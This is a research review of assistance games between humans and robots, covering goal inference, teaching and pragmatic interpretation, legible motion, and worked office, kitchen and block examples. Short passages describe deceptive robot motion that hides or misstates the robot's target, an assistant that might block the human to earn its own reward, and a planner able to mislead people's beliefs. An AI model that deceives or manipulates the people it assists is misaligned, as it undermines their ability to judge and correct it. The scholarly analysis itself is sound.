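# Pedagogic, legible and deceptive robot actions in sequential assistance games

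## Assistance games and how an action becomes evidence

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and a machine working on one task. Both receive the same payoff, but only the person knows the goal that determines it. The machine has to infer the goal from what the person does, and the person has a reason to make this easy because they benefit from good help. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the model its standard form and called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL. Recent papers mostly call it an "assistance game". Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trace the idea back to the closely related "hidden-goal" problems that Fern and colleagues described in 2014.

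The name CIRL refers to what the robot learns from the human, but the human also draws conclusions from what the robot does. When she sees it fetch a pan, hesitate over a drawer or start on the wrong wall, she judges what it has inferred about her goals and whether she can leave it unsupervised. Her conclusions may be right or wrong, and the robot can take them into account when choosing its actions.

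The model was a response to problems with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goal from her behaviour by assuming that she pursues it efficiently. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found two flaws in using this technique to give robots the right goals. The first, which is easy to fix, is that a robot that watches a woman and learns that she wants coffee should want her to get it, rather than want coffee itself. The second, which is harder to fix, is that making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone to make it. A good teacher also shows where the spare supplies are and what to do about a pot left on the hot plate, and a learner who assumes efficiency cannot make sense of these demonstrations.

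### The game

Call the human H and the robot R. The game has these parts:

- a set of states of the world, S, with s for the current one;
- a set of actions for H and another for R;
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and the two actions;
- a set Θ of possible goals, one of which, θ, is the true one, and a reward function r(s, a_H, a_R; θ) that both players share;
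- a probability distribution P₀ over starting states and goals, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The game starts by drawing s and θ from P₀. H sees s and θ, R sees only s, and both players know P₀. At each step, the players observe the state, act, see each other's action and receive the same reward, and then the game moves to the next state. The order of moves varies between papers. In the 2016 version, H and R act simultaneously. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017), H sees R's action before choosing hers, while in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), H acts first and R responds. The order determines which player, if either, can learn from the other's action before acting in the same step.

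The shared reward alone gives H an incentive to teach and R an incentive to learn, since H does better with a partner that knows θ. R keeps track of what it has learned in a belief, b, which assigns a probability to each possible goal.

A policy is a rule for what an agent does given what it has seen. Only H's policy can depend on θ. An optimal policy pair is the human policy and robot policy that together give the highest expected shared payoff. Finding the best pair for two agents with different information is in general extremely hard, because each must allow for everything the other may have seen. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that assistance games avoid the worst of this difficulty. Their argument uses an imaginary coordinator who sees whatever both players see and gives each of them instructions at every step. R gets an action, while H gets a rule of the form "if your goal is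 θ, do this", because the coordinator does not know θ. Nothing else is private, so the coordinator faces a planning problem for a single agent with one hidden fact (a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP). Some optimal pair therefore depends only on the current state, θ and b, and the earlier history matters only through its effect on b.

The coordinator is imaginary, though, and an optimal pair is the best that H and R can do if they settle everything before H learns θ. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a blue button and a red one. H and R coordinate perfectly if R fetches the blue object when H presses blue, but they do just as well if R always fetches the red object when she presses blue, provided she knows it will. Both conventions are stable, and optimality alone does not determine which one they use. A real user who walks up to a robot has not agreed on a convention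 with it beforehand.

Computation is a further obstacle. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study a repeated version in which H's goal may change from round to round and R sees only her action before it responds. With ten possible goals and ten actions for each player, there are 10²⁰ policy pairs. They prove that no fast algorithm can guarantee, over many rounds, more than a fraction 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the reward the best fixed pair would have earned, unless two classes of computational problem that most theorists think are different turn out to be the same. They also give algorithms that reach that fraction. The problem is hard because each human action both earns reward and carries a signal.

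### From one action to a belief

Bayes' rule turns an action into a change of belief. The new probability of a goal is proportional to its old probability times the chance that someone with that goal would have acted in this way:

b′(θ) = b(θ) · P(a | θ) / Σ b(θ′) · P(a | θ′), where the sum runs over all possible goals θ′.

The rule needs a model of how people choose, P(a | θ). The usual model is Boltzmann-rational, in which H chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × its value under θ). At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always choosing the best action.

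In a simplified version of an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, H wants office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. She can make two items, and R can then make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose only two goals are possible, θ = ¼ (she prefers staples) and θ = ¾ (she prefers paperclips), and R initially considers them equally likely. H makes two staples. Under θ = ¼, that is worth 1.5 to her, against 1 for one of each and 0.5 for two paperclips. Under θ = ¾, the values are reversed. With β = 2, an H who prefers staples makes two staples with probability 0.67, and an H who prefers paperclips does so with probability 0.09. R's belief that she prefers staples therefore rises from 0.50 to 0.67/(0.67 + 0.09), or 0.88.

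Before H acted, R's average estimate of θ was ½, so making 50 of each (worth 50) was better than making 90 of one kind (worth 45). Afterwards the estimate is about 0.31, so making 90 staples (worth about 62) is better.

The result of this calculation depends on the prior and on β. If R had started with only a 10% belief in staples, the same action would have raised it to 0.45, and R would have switched from making 90 paperclips to making 50 of each, still short of the 90 staples H wanted. In the example, a higher β makes the evidence stronger, and at β = 5 the belief rises to 0.99, but this does not hold for every pair of goals. If the two goals were instead θ = 0.1 and θ = 0.3, both of which favour staples, then at β = 2 H's making two staples would raise the belief in θ = 0.1 only from 0.50 to 0.57. As β grows without limit, that belief returns to 0.50, because a faultless H would make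 two staples under either goal. R could tell these goals apart only through H's occasional mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw the same pattern in simulated navigation tasks, where R did best when it expected H to be moderately reliable and worse when it expected H to be either very noisy or perfect.

The Boltzmann model describes people only roughly. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in a Minecraft-like game and tested how well several models predicted their moves. A model trained to approximate Boltzmann rationality had a cross-entropy, a measure of prediction error, of about 12, compared with about 2 for models that imitated human data. It also built far too fast, completing 79% of the house in three minutes, while people completed 25%. Five builders is a small sample, and a game with over 20,000 possible actions is a hard test, so the Boltzmann model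 may do better where people choose among a handful of options. Still, when R updates b with great confidence, some of that confidence comes from the use of a convenient formula.

### What a robot's action can reveal

H can apply the same rule to R. Dragan (2017) models the human observer's update this way in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*. The observer assumes that the robot is roughly rational, considers how likely its motion would be under each hypothesis about it, and updates her belief accordingly.

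In the game as defined above, an ideal H would learn nothing from R's actions, because R has no private information. Both players know P₀ and see the state and every action, so, as Lazarski and Fernández Fisac point out, either can compute b under any given human policy. If H also knows R's policy, she can predict its next action. Fisac and colleagues concede that a real human cannot observe b, and assume that she computes it or infers it from the robot's behaviour. R's actions become evidence when H lacks at least one of four things the ideal player has.

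H may not know what R believes her goal is, but R's actions can show her. In the office example, suppose H makes two staples and R then makes 50 of each item. R does this only if its average estimate of θ lies between 4/9 and 5/9, so H can infer that R's initial belief in staples was below 18%. Similarly, the assistant that Laidlaw and colleagues trained built the walls of a house too tall, which showed the player what it thought the plan was. When she broke one block, it removed the other extra blocks.

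She may not know what R will do next, even if she knows what it is trying to achieve. For example, a robot with several places to visit can go to them in many orders. Dragan describes a planner that chooses the robot's first stop so that only one sensible route remains, even though this makes the route somewhat longer, and reports that people coordinated more easily with such robots.

The human may not know what R can do. *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone steering a robot arm for the first time. She expects it to start and stop instantly, but when she gestures forward, the arm lags, so she revises her idea of its inertia.

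R may also have seen facts about the world that H has not. If a robot that has just come up from the cellar begins to carry sandbags, H has reason to think that water is getting in. The basic game cannot represent this because both players see the whole state. A partially observable version can, because it allows each player to see only part of the state.

A single motion can bear on several of these at once. Dragan reports that people judge a robot's confidence from the timing of its movements and also guess the weight of what it carries. A slow lift might then mean that the box is heavy or that the robot is unsure it is the one H wanted. H's conclusion depends on which explanations she considers. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020) gives the example of an office robot that cannot move upwards and takes a path that puts the mail out of its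 reach. An observer who knows that mail and coffee are the only possible errands can now be sure the robot is fetching coffee. The paper adds that the standard measure does not apply to an observer who does not know the possible errands.

The robot's own goal is missing from the four, and in the pure model it has to be. R wants whatever θ says, so "the robot's intentions" can mean only its belief about θ and the plan it has made on that belief. When R does something H dislikes, she can put it down to a mistaken belief, to bad luck, or to a P₀ that left out her real goal. (The last is serious: if b gives a goal zero probability, Bayes' rule multiplies zero by something, and no action of hers can bring that goal back.)

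A robot with the wrong objective has to be added to the model. The more general game in Dragan allows for one because the robot has its own reward function, with parameters that the human does not know. Wrong objectives can also arise in practice. An early assistant that Laidlaw and colleagues trained built almost nothing. To make the reward less noisy and get the assistant to act more, they tried rewarding it only for its own actions. They noted that this no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous, since such an assistant may gain by keeping the human from placing blocks so that it can place them itself. Someone watching the first few blocks go down might not be able to tell this assistant from one trained to solve the assistance game. The human can correct a robot's mistaken belief about θ by breaking a block, but this gives a robot that is not pursuing θ no reason to change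 what it does.

### Teaching, legible and deceptive actions

A pedagogic, or teaching, action is one an agent chooses partly to teach whoever is watching. Dragan compares a gymnastics coach, who simplifies and exaggerates, with a gymnast at the Olympics. In an assistance game, either player can be the teacher, and a learner who knows the other player is teaching can infer more from each action. This kind of interpretation is called pragmatic.

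Legible motion lets an observer infer the robot's goal early and with confidence. Predictable motion is what someone who already knows the goal would expect. *Integrating Human Observer Inferences into Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) treats the two as inferences in opposite directions, from action to goal and from goal to action. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) found in experiments that the most legible motion may not be the most predictable. For example, a robot arm reaching for the right-hand of two bottles moves predictably if it goes straight to the bottle, and legibly if it swings out wide to the right, which shows the observer early on that it isn't reaching for the left one.

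Deceptive motion exploits the inferences an observer draws from a robot's movement. *Deceptive robot motion* (Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa, 2015) defines deception as communicating false information or hiding information altogether, and studies robots that conceal which object they are heading for. A deceptive motion may therefore leave the observer with a false belief or merely uncertain.

In these studies of motion, "goal" means the robot's target, which the robot knows and the person does not, whereas in an assistance game the human knows θ. The two are compatible because the bottle R reaches for is its best guess at the bottle H wants. Legible motion therefore shows her b while it is still easy to correct.

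How much H loses when R misreads her depends on the order of events. Suppose H prefers paperclips but made two staples by one of her 9% slips. R, now 88% sure that she prefers staples, makes 90 of them. They are worth 22.5 to her instead of the 67.5 she could have had, and she discovers the error too late to correct it. Suppose instead that R works in two half-size batches and H can say plainly what she wants in between. If R starts with 45 staples, she sees the error and speaks up, and the second batch is 45 paperclips, for a total of 45. If R starts with 25 of each, nothing looks wrong, so she stays silent and R makes 45 staples next, for a total of 36.25. The mixed batch is worth more to her at first (25 against 11.25) but leaves her with less in total, because her decision whether to speak depends on what the first batch showed her. The off-switch game has the same structure reduced to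 one choice, and the later decision is whether to let the robot continue at all.

Over longer interactions, the robot's actions affect more than one decision. Tian and colleagues model how a person's beliefs about the robot, the world and her own preferences change with each observation. They fit this model to data from real people, and the robot uses it to plan. In a user study with a seven-jointed arm, the method helped people become better operators. However, the planner steers people's beliefs in whatever direction its reward favours. It teaches when the reward favours good operators, but nothing in the procedure itself would stop it from misleading people under a different reward.

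## Teaching by acting and interpreting the lesson

People learn more from an example when they know that someone chose it to teach them. Cognitive scientists had a mathematical account of this before roboticists borrowed it. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, consider a teacher who knows a concept h and picks an example d for a learner who does not know it. Each reasons about the other:

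P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) · P(h)

The teacher favours examples that would lead the learner to the right concept, and α sets how strongly she favours them. The learner applies Bayes' rule, using the teacher's probability of choosing each example as the likelihood. The two equations depend on each other, so a solution, called a fixed point, must satisfy both at once.

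Suppose a cook is equally likely to want a sandwich (bread and meat) or soup (bread, meat and tomatoes), and she puts one ingredient on the table. If she picks at random from her recipe, bread means she wants a sandwich with probability 60%. A cook who wants soup and teaches with α = 1 therefore puts out tomatoes 56% of the time, instead of a third. This makes bread better evidence for a sandwich (69%), which gives her more reason to choose tomatoes. Repeating this reasoning converges to her choosing tomatoes for soup two times in three, and bread meaning a sandwich with probability 75%. Bread is stronger evidence than under random choice because the learner considers that a cook who wanted soup would probably have put out tomatoes.

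The equations have another solution, in which the cook always puts out tomatoes for soup and bread can only mean a sandwich. Shafto and colleagues acknowledge that there are usually several solutions, and they choose one by fixing the starting point, normally a person who picks true examples at random.

They tested the account with 73 students who played a game about rectangles. Eighteen of them saw a rectangle on a screen and marked points inside or outside it to help a learner find it. Per unit of area, 87% of their inside points fell in the corners and 97% of their outside points lay close to the edge, as the equations predict. Learners who believed that a teacher had picked two inside points drew rectangles with those points near the corners, while learners who had picked the points themselves did not. Contrary to the prediction, when the lesson consisted of one inside point and one outside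 point, learners who had not first played the teacher tended to put the inside point away from the corners. Learners who had taught first matched the prediction, so some people may need practice at teaching before they can interpret a lesson.

A second experiment used lines of varying length. Nearly half of the 28 participants acting as teachers who could show only three lines chose a short, a medium and a long one, although a random draw would mostly give three medium ones. Another 84 people then judged new lines, and those who thought a teacher had picked their examples generalised less widely than those who thought the examples were random. Participants in both experiments reasoned about an imagined teacher or learner, with no partner present.

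### Showing and doing

In these experiments the teacher only taught, but a person with a robot usually has a job to do as well. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) studies how people behave when the job itself is the lesson. In its model, an observer watches someone's path, assumes that she is simply pursuing a reward with some noise, and infers the reward by Bayes' rule. Someone who is showing the task chooses a path with probability proportional to how well this observer would infer the reward from it, raised to a power α. The model has no further levels of reasoning, because the observer does not suspect that anyone is teaching.

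In the first experiment, 60 online workers moved around a grid with three possible goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the right goal. Others were showing the goal to a partner, who would see their moves but did not know the goal, and their bonus depended on how well the partner did afterwards. For two of the goals, one route rules out the other goals sooner, according to the model. People showing the goal took that route on 1.82 of three trials on average, compared with 1.05 for people just doing the task, even though reaching the goal would have revealed it anyway. The model predicted no difference for the third goal, but people showing it swerved more often on the way there, perhaps to make a later straight run look deliberate.

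In the second experiment, Ho and colleagues asked 60 people to teach a more general lesson about which of three tile colours were safe to step on and which cost points. People doing the task took efficient routes, while people showing it wandered across the safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when plain white ones were available, and looped back and forth over the border between two safe colours. The researchers then gave both sets of paths to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which recovered the true rewards more accurately from the paths of people showing the task.

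*Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) describes teaching by acting as a combination of instrumental planning, which aims to change the world, and belief-directed planning, which aims to change what an observer believes. A father who ties his daughter's shoes slowly, with exaggerated loops, is doing both and has to trade one off against the other.

In an assistance game, H teaches only to increase the reward, so H will not give up any reward to correct a false belief that does not affect R's behaviour. Fisac and colleagues stress that this differs from the model of Shafto and colleagues, in which the teacher's goal is the learner's belief itself.

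### Why an expert demonstration falls short

H has a reason to teach whenever R's later actions depend on what she does now. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied an assistance game with two phases, in which H and R take turns while R learns, and then R acts alone. An "expert" H does whatever gets the most reward on her own turn. R's best response to an expert H is to use standard inverse reinforcement learning, then do whatever is best for its average estimate of θ. They proved that in some games H's best response to this R is to stop behaving like an expert.

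The proof uses the office supplies example from the previous section, where a paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, but lets θ be anything between 0 and 1. An expert makes two staples when θ is below ½, two paperclips when it is above ½, and one of each only when it is exactly ½. A robot that expects this makes 90 staples after seeing two staples, and 50 of each item after seeing one of each.

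When θ = 0.49, two staples earn H 1.02 and R's 90 staples earn another 45.9, for a total of 46.92. A mixed pair earns 1 and R's response to it earns 50, for a total of 51. H gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on R's. The mixed pair gives the higher total for every θ between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 to 0.55). R's responses stay the same when it takes this behaviour into account, so the two policies are best responses to each other.

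A simulation gave a similar result. H steered around a grid for half the available time, and then R acted alone from a random starting point. The expert demonstration went straight to the spot with the highest reward and stayed there, so R learned where that spot was and little else. An algorithm chose the instructive demonstration for its effect on R, and that demonstration visited both good areas. Across 500 randomly drawn goals, with either three or ten features, the instructive demonstrations beat the expert ones on every measure the researchers used. H was a program, so the simulation shows how much a skilled teacher could gain but not whether people teach that way.

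### The pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium

In the theorem and the simulation, R still interprets H literally, as if she ignored what R learns from her actions. Fisac and colleagues let both players adjust. Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ) is the best total reward the pair can expect when the state is s, R's belief is b, the actions are a_H and a_R, and the true goal is θ. R moves first at each turn. Four equations describe the solution.

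H chooses a_H according to the Boltzmann model with Q as the value: π_H(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ)). Q includes future rewards, which depend on what R will believe after seeing a_H. H therefore teaches to the extent that doing so increases Q, and the formula needs no extra term for teaching.

After seeing H's action, R updates its belief by b′(θ) ∝ π_H(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) · b(θ). R is pragmatic because the likelihood is H's own policy from the first equation. A literal robot would instead use the policy of a human who ignores R's learning.

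R picks the a_R that maximises Σ b(θ) · π_H(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) · Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ), summed over goals θ and human actions a_H. It averages over goals because it does not know θ. Since Q depends on later beliefs, R may prefer an action because H's reply to it will be informative about θ.

The value of acting now is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, as given by the Bellman equation Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ) = r(s, a_H, a_R; θ) + γ · E[Q(s′, b′, a′_H, a′_R; θ)]. The expectation is over the next state and H's next action, and a′_R is the action R would choose in s′ with belief b′.

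In an ordinary planning problem, one can solve the last equation backwards from the final step because the transition rules do not depend on the values. Here they do, because Q at each step depends on R's next action, which depends on b′, and computing b′ requires π_H, which is a function of that same Q. One can still work backwards, since the values at the following step are already known, but at each step one must solve for Q, π_H and b′ together so that H's choices and R's interpretation are consistent with each other.

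### Soup, salad and a wait

Fisac and colleagues tested this in ChefWorld, a simulated kitchen with spinach, tomatoes and bread. Soup needs puréed tomatoes, toasted bread and no spinach, while salad needs chopped tomatoes, chopped spinach and toasted bread. Either player can chop and slice, but only R can purée and toast. The pair scores only if they finish the meal H has in mind, and she does not tell R which it is.

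In their example, H wants soup, but R initially expects salad. On the second turn, H waits. If she had wanted salad and known that R was learning from her, she would have added spinach, so a pragmatic R concludes that she wants soup. A literal R sees the same actions but does not reach this conclusion.

A simplified example with illustrative numbers shows where the difference comes from. Suppose R assigns a probability of 80% to salad and 20% to soup, β = 5, and the right meal is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. H can chop spinach or wait. Chopping spinach rules out soup, so R then makes salad. If H waits, R makes whichever meal it considers more likely and adds any spinach itself.

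A literal R assumes that H acts as if R already knew her recipe. Under that assumption, someone who wanted salad would not mind who chopped the spinach and would wait half the time, while someone who wanted soup would wait 99% of the time. The wait lowers R's belief in salad only from 80% to 67%, so R still makes salad.

Suppose instead that R will treat a wait as a request for soup. An H who wants salad would then get soup if she waited, and at β = 5 she would do so by mistake only 0.7% of the time. A wait therefore lowers R's belief that H wants salad from 80% to 3%, so R makes soup, and the interpretation is self-consistent. At β = 1, H is more erratic. If she wanted salad, she would wait by mistake 27% of the time, so a wait would lower R's belief only to 60%. R would then make salad, so the interpretation is not self-consistent.

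Fisac and colleagues also computed solutions for four recipes, to which R initially assigned equal probability. The table shows the share of games in which the pair cooked the right meal.

| How H acts and how R interprets her | β = 1 | β = 2.5 | β = 5 | Fully rational H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H acts as an expert, literal R | 24% | 38% | 46% | 71% |
| Pedagogic H, pragmatic R | 29% | 70% | 97% | 100% |

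At β = 1, neither pair does much better than guessing at random among four recipes. With a moderately noisy H (β = 2.5), the pedagogic pair does about as well as the literal pair does with a faultless H. But both players behave differently from row to row, so the table can't separate the effect of H's teaching from that of R's interpretation, or show what happens if R expects a lesson that H isn't giving. No people took part, and the 97% applies to a simulated H who follows the same formula that R uses to interpret her.

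### Knowing what the robot believes

H's policy in these equations depends on b, R's current belief, because she needs to know it to choose the right lesson. In ChefWorld, she would have no reason to signal soup to a robot that already expected it. But if R had begun 99.5% sure of salad, waiting would no longer be enough, because R would still think salad more likely even if it took the wait as a request for soup. If H mistakenly thought R only slightly favoured salad, she would rely on a hint too weak to work.

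A real H has to infer b, largely from how R behaves, and Fisac and colleagues treat her errors as part of the noise that β describes. She therefore uses R's actions to judge what R has understood, and fits the next lesson to that.

In the equations, H already knows b, so R's choice rule gives no credit to an action that would show her what it believes. If she instead has to infer b from R's behaviour, R has a reason to choose actions that make the inference easy. Treating her errors as random noise also seems optimistic. If R spends its first turns toasting bread, which both meals need, most people will be unsure what it believes, and those who assume that it has understood will all make the same mistake.

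Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication*, show that the model of Shafto and colleagues amounts to an optimal transport problem, which asks for the most efficient way to turn one probability distribution into another. They prove that when teacher and learner start from slightly different assumptions about each other, the best plans also differ only slightly. Models that run only a step or two of the mutual reasoning are much more sensitive to such differences, they add. They count the work of Ho and colleagues and of Fisac and colleagues among these, although Fisac and colleagues present theirs as a full fixed point. The proof covers only pure communication, in which a message affects nothing but beliefs, whereas an action such as chopping a tomato also changes the physical world.

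### Several conventions that work equally well

The blue and red buttons from the previous section illustrate a circular problem with two solutions. If H and R settle on different ones, R misreads H's presses. With two equally likely goals and β = 5, a single press would then leave R 99% sure of the wrong object. A pragmatic robot is fast because it draws strong conclusions from little evidence, so it also makes confident mistakes when that evidence means something else.

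Some conventions are also worse than others. In the soup and salad example at β = 5, R could make salad after any wait. H would then wait half the time whether she wants soup or salad, because waiting would not change her meal. The wait would carry no information, R's belief that H wants salad would stay at 80%, and making salad would remain its best response. This convention is as self-consistent as treating the wait as a request for soup, but it gives salad to every H who wants soup.

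People usually settle such matters by all choosing whichever option stands out, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point. Fisac and colleagues think robots that work with people will have to account for this, but their solution includes no method for doing so. *Communication in Action* offers a partial answer. Its framework starts with someone who acts only to get the job done, adds an observer who interprets her actions on that assumption, then adds a demonstrator who plans for that observer, and stops after a few levels. An action's meaning in this process develops from what the action ordinarily achieves, so spinach could hardly come to mean soup. Button presses have no ordinary effect to build on, apart from the matching colours.

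### The cost of computing a solution

Fisac and colleagues solved their two-recipe example by dividing R's possible beliefs into a grid, and they warn that the general problem remains intractable. The imaginary coordinator from the previous section must also consider every pairing of an action for R with a rule for H, and the number of rules grows exponentially with the number of goals. With three ingredients, each player has four actions, including waiting. Four recipes then give 4⁴ = 256 possible rules for H and 4 × 256 = 1,024 joint instructions, and each further recipe multiplies both numbers by four.

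Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that a planner need not search over H's decision rules. It works backwards through conditional plans for R, each of which specifies an action now and a further plan for every action H might take in reply. Given such a plan, the planner can calculate H's best action under each goal, because she knows θ and the plan fixes how R will respond. It keeps only that action for H, so it has to search over only R's four actions. They prove that the resulting plan is still optimal when H is rational. The calculation needs only H's values for her actions, so it also works for a Boltzmann-rational H or any other whose choices depend on those values.

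This also removes the circularity in the equilibrium equations, because H responds to a plan and R uses its belief only to pick the plan with the highest expected value. The process also eliminates poor conventions. In the soup and salad example at β = 5, making soup after a wait succeeds 99% of the time and making salad regardless succeeds 80% of the time, so R adopts the first plan. At β = 1, the first plan succeeds only 73% of the time, so R does better to ignore the wait. The method cannot choose between conventions of equal value, such as those for the buttons, and it still assumes that H knows how R will respond to her.

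The new method was much faster than the older exact one. On a cooking game with two ingredients, the older method took 4.4 seconds for two recipes and 395 seconds for three, then ran out of memory at four. The new method took 0.07 seconds for two recipes, 0.11 seconds for three and 0.31 seconds for six. With three ingredients, the new method took five seconds, while the older one had not finished after two hours. The new method also slows down as the number of ingredients grows, and for larger games the researchers built the same idea into approximate planners.

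Faster planning let Malik and colleagues examine solutions to games with three ingredients. In one game, H wants a sandwich or tomato soup, and R begins by preparing meat, which both need. A literal pair can then fail, because an H who wants soup may pick any ingredient, including those a sandwich also needs. Across the games they compared, literal pairs failed up to half the time. In the best solution, H prepares tomatoes if she wants soup and waits if she wants a sandwich. Waiting slows the cooking, but preparing bread or meat might confuse R. When she waits, R can infer that she wants a sandwich, because she would have prepared tomatoes for soup. Waiting meant soup in ChefWorld but rules it out here, because its meaning depends on what else H could have done.

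The researchers also ran a small pilot study to test whether people behave this way. Twelve participants, ten of them men and ten with a technical background, cooked with two virtual robots, one that solved the assistance game and one that used inverse reinforcement learning. The robot moved first and each pair had two steps, so neither could finish a recipe alone. Across all tasks, the difference in success was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The robots did about equally well with two, three or four recipes, but the assistance-game robot did significantly better with five. Ten participants preferred it and nine found it easier to work with.

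Many participants said they had behaved similarly with both robots, and one said she picked ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as fast as she could. That fits the idea that people teach without prompting, but the experimenters had told everyone beforehand which robot was a "student" that expected teaching and which was an "observer" that would only watch. Most users of a real robot would have to guess whether it expected teaching, and the robot would have to infer whether they were teaching.

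## When the robot misjudges whether it is being taught

If H is just doing the task, a pragmatic robot mistakes her actions for teaching and infers too much from them. A literal robot misses some of what she is trying to convey when she is teaching.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked whether it is worse for a robot to think it is being taught when it isn't, or to fail to realize that it is. In their example, a robot watches someone walk to a destination. The robot knows that the pavement is always allowed and has to learn whether the grass is too. If the grass is allowed, a literal human, who only wants to arrive, is equally likely to take either route, while a pedagogic human always takes the grass to show that it is allowed.

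Suppose the robot starts with even odds that the grass is forbidden and sees the human take the pavement. A literal robot's belief rises to two thirds, while a pragmatic robot becomes certain. The literal robot infers too little if she was teaching, and the pragmatic robot infers too much if she wasn't.

Some illustrative payoffs show what this costs. The robot now has a delivery of its own, for which the grass would be a shortcut. Choosing the right route is worth 1, the wrong one 0, and asking her first 0.8, because it takes time. After seeing her on the pavement, the literal robot asks and the pragmatic robot goes round. After seeing her on the grass, both cut across. The average payoffs are:

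| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic human | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Literal human | 0.85 | 0.75 |

Milli and Dragan proved that the four pairings come in this order in every game with a shared payoff, although some may tie. Write U(H, R) for the payoff, with H₀ and R₀ for the literal human and robot and H₁ and R₁ for the pedagogic human and pragmatic robot. Then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

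Each inequality follows from a definition. The pragmatic robot is the best response to a pedagogic human, so no other robot does better with her. A pedagogic human, by definition, does at least as well with the literal robot as a literal human would. The literal robot is the best response to a literal human. The inequalities hold even if H doesn't teach well, as long as her teaching doesn't make things worse.

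The literal robot's two payoffs therefore always lie between the pragmatic robot's two, which makes it the safer choice for a designer who knows nothing about the user. But it isn't necessarily better on average. In the grass example, the pragmatic robot does better on average if more than half of the people it meets are teaching.

### People who were trying to teach

Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on the paths that Ho and colleagues had recorded in their coloured-tile experiment. Each of the three colours could be safe or carry a penalty, so there were eight possible goals. They gave the paths to a literal robot and a pragmatic one, and counted how often each assigned the highest probability to the true goal. The pragmatic robot assumed that a teacher values both her points and each step that raises a literal robot's belief in the true goal.

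As predicted, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who were just doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. With people who were teaching, the literal robot did slightly better than the pragmatic one, but the difference was not statistically significant. When simulated teachers followed the formulas exactly, the pragmatic robot did better than the literal one, as expected.

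One explanation is that some people in the teaching group weren't really teaching. The literal model better described 89.7% of the people who were just doing the task, but the pedagogic model better described only 70.0% of those asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which only 70% taught, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by about ten points to 90%, and the literal robot's hardly changed. That is not enough to explain the result, because the simulated pragmatic robot would still have beaten the literal one with 90% accuracy. The real teachers must also have departed from the model in ways nobody has identified.

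Milli and Dragan also tried a model of the teachers in which each action comes from the pedagogic model with some probability and from the literal model otherwise. It predicted the teachers' actions far better than either pure model, but a pragmatic robot that used it inferred their goals no more accurately.

They offer a small counterexample to show how this can happen. There are two goals, A and B, and three actions. In the data, people with goal A took action 1 twice and action 2 once, and people with goal B took action 2 twice and action 3 four times. One model matches these frequencies exactly. Another wrongly expects people with goal B to take action 2 two thirds of the time. The accurate model makes the observed actions four times as probable, but the inaccurate one gives a higher probability to the true goals (4/27, or 0.148, against 0.125). Only action 2 is ambiguous, and there the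 inaccurate model leans towards B, which happens to be right two times in three. (The paper prints the figure for the inaccurate model as 8/81, which would reverse the result, but its own tables give 4/27.)

The counterexample depends on the robot's prior, which treats A and B as equally likely although B is twice as common in the data. The inaccurate model partly corrects for that error. With the right prior, the accurate model would do better, by 0.148 to 0.128. A model that predicts better can therefore lead to worse inference, but the example does not establish that this caused the failure with the tiles.

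Milli and Dragan suggest building robots that are easier to teach, instead of robots that assume they have a good teacher. Their evidence comes from one experiment in which people taught once, for a human learner they never saw, so they had no chance to notice that a robot had misunderstood them.

### What a literal robot cannot learn

In July 2026, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac replied to this argument. They do not dispute the ranking, but they show that a literal robot can leave H with no influence over what it ends up doing.

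In their example, H wants one of two shapes made from four blocks. She places the first block and R puts one on top of it, which suits both shapes. Each then adds one more block. The wide shape needs both at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 and each wrong one loses 1.

If H wants the wide shape, the most telling thing she can do is put her block at the side. A literal robot reasons that a faultless H who wanted the wide shape would certainly do this, and one who wanted the tall shape would do it half the time, since she needs a block in both places. If b is its belief in the wide shape, the new belief is

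b′ = b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b).

A prior of 0.2 rises to 0.33. R adds to whichever shape it thinks more likely, which is still the tall one, so it finishes that shape by putting its block on top. If H puts her own block on top instead, R finishes the tall shape by putting one at the side. Whenever b starts below one third, H cannot get what she wants. Acting more carefully won't help, because the formula already assumes she makes no mistakes, and any noise would lower the belief further.

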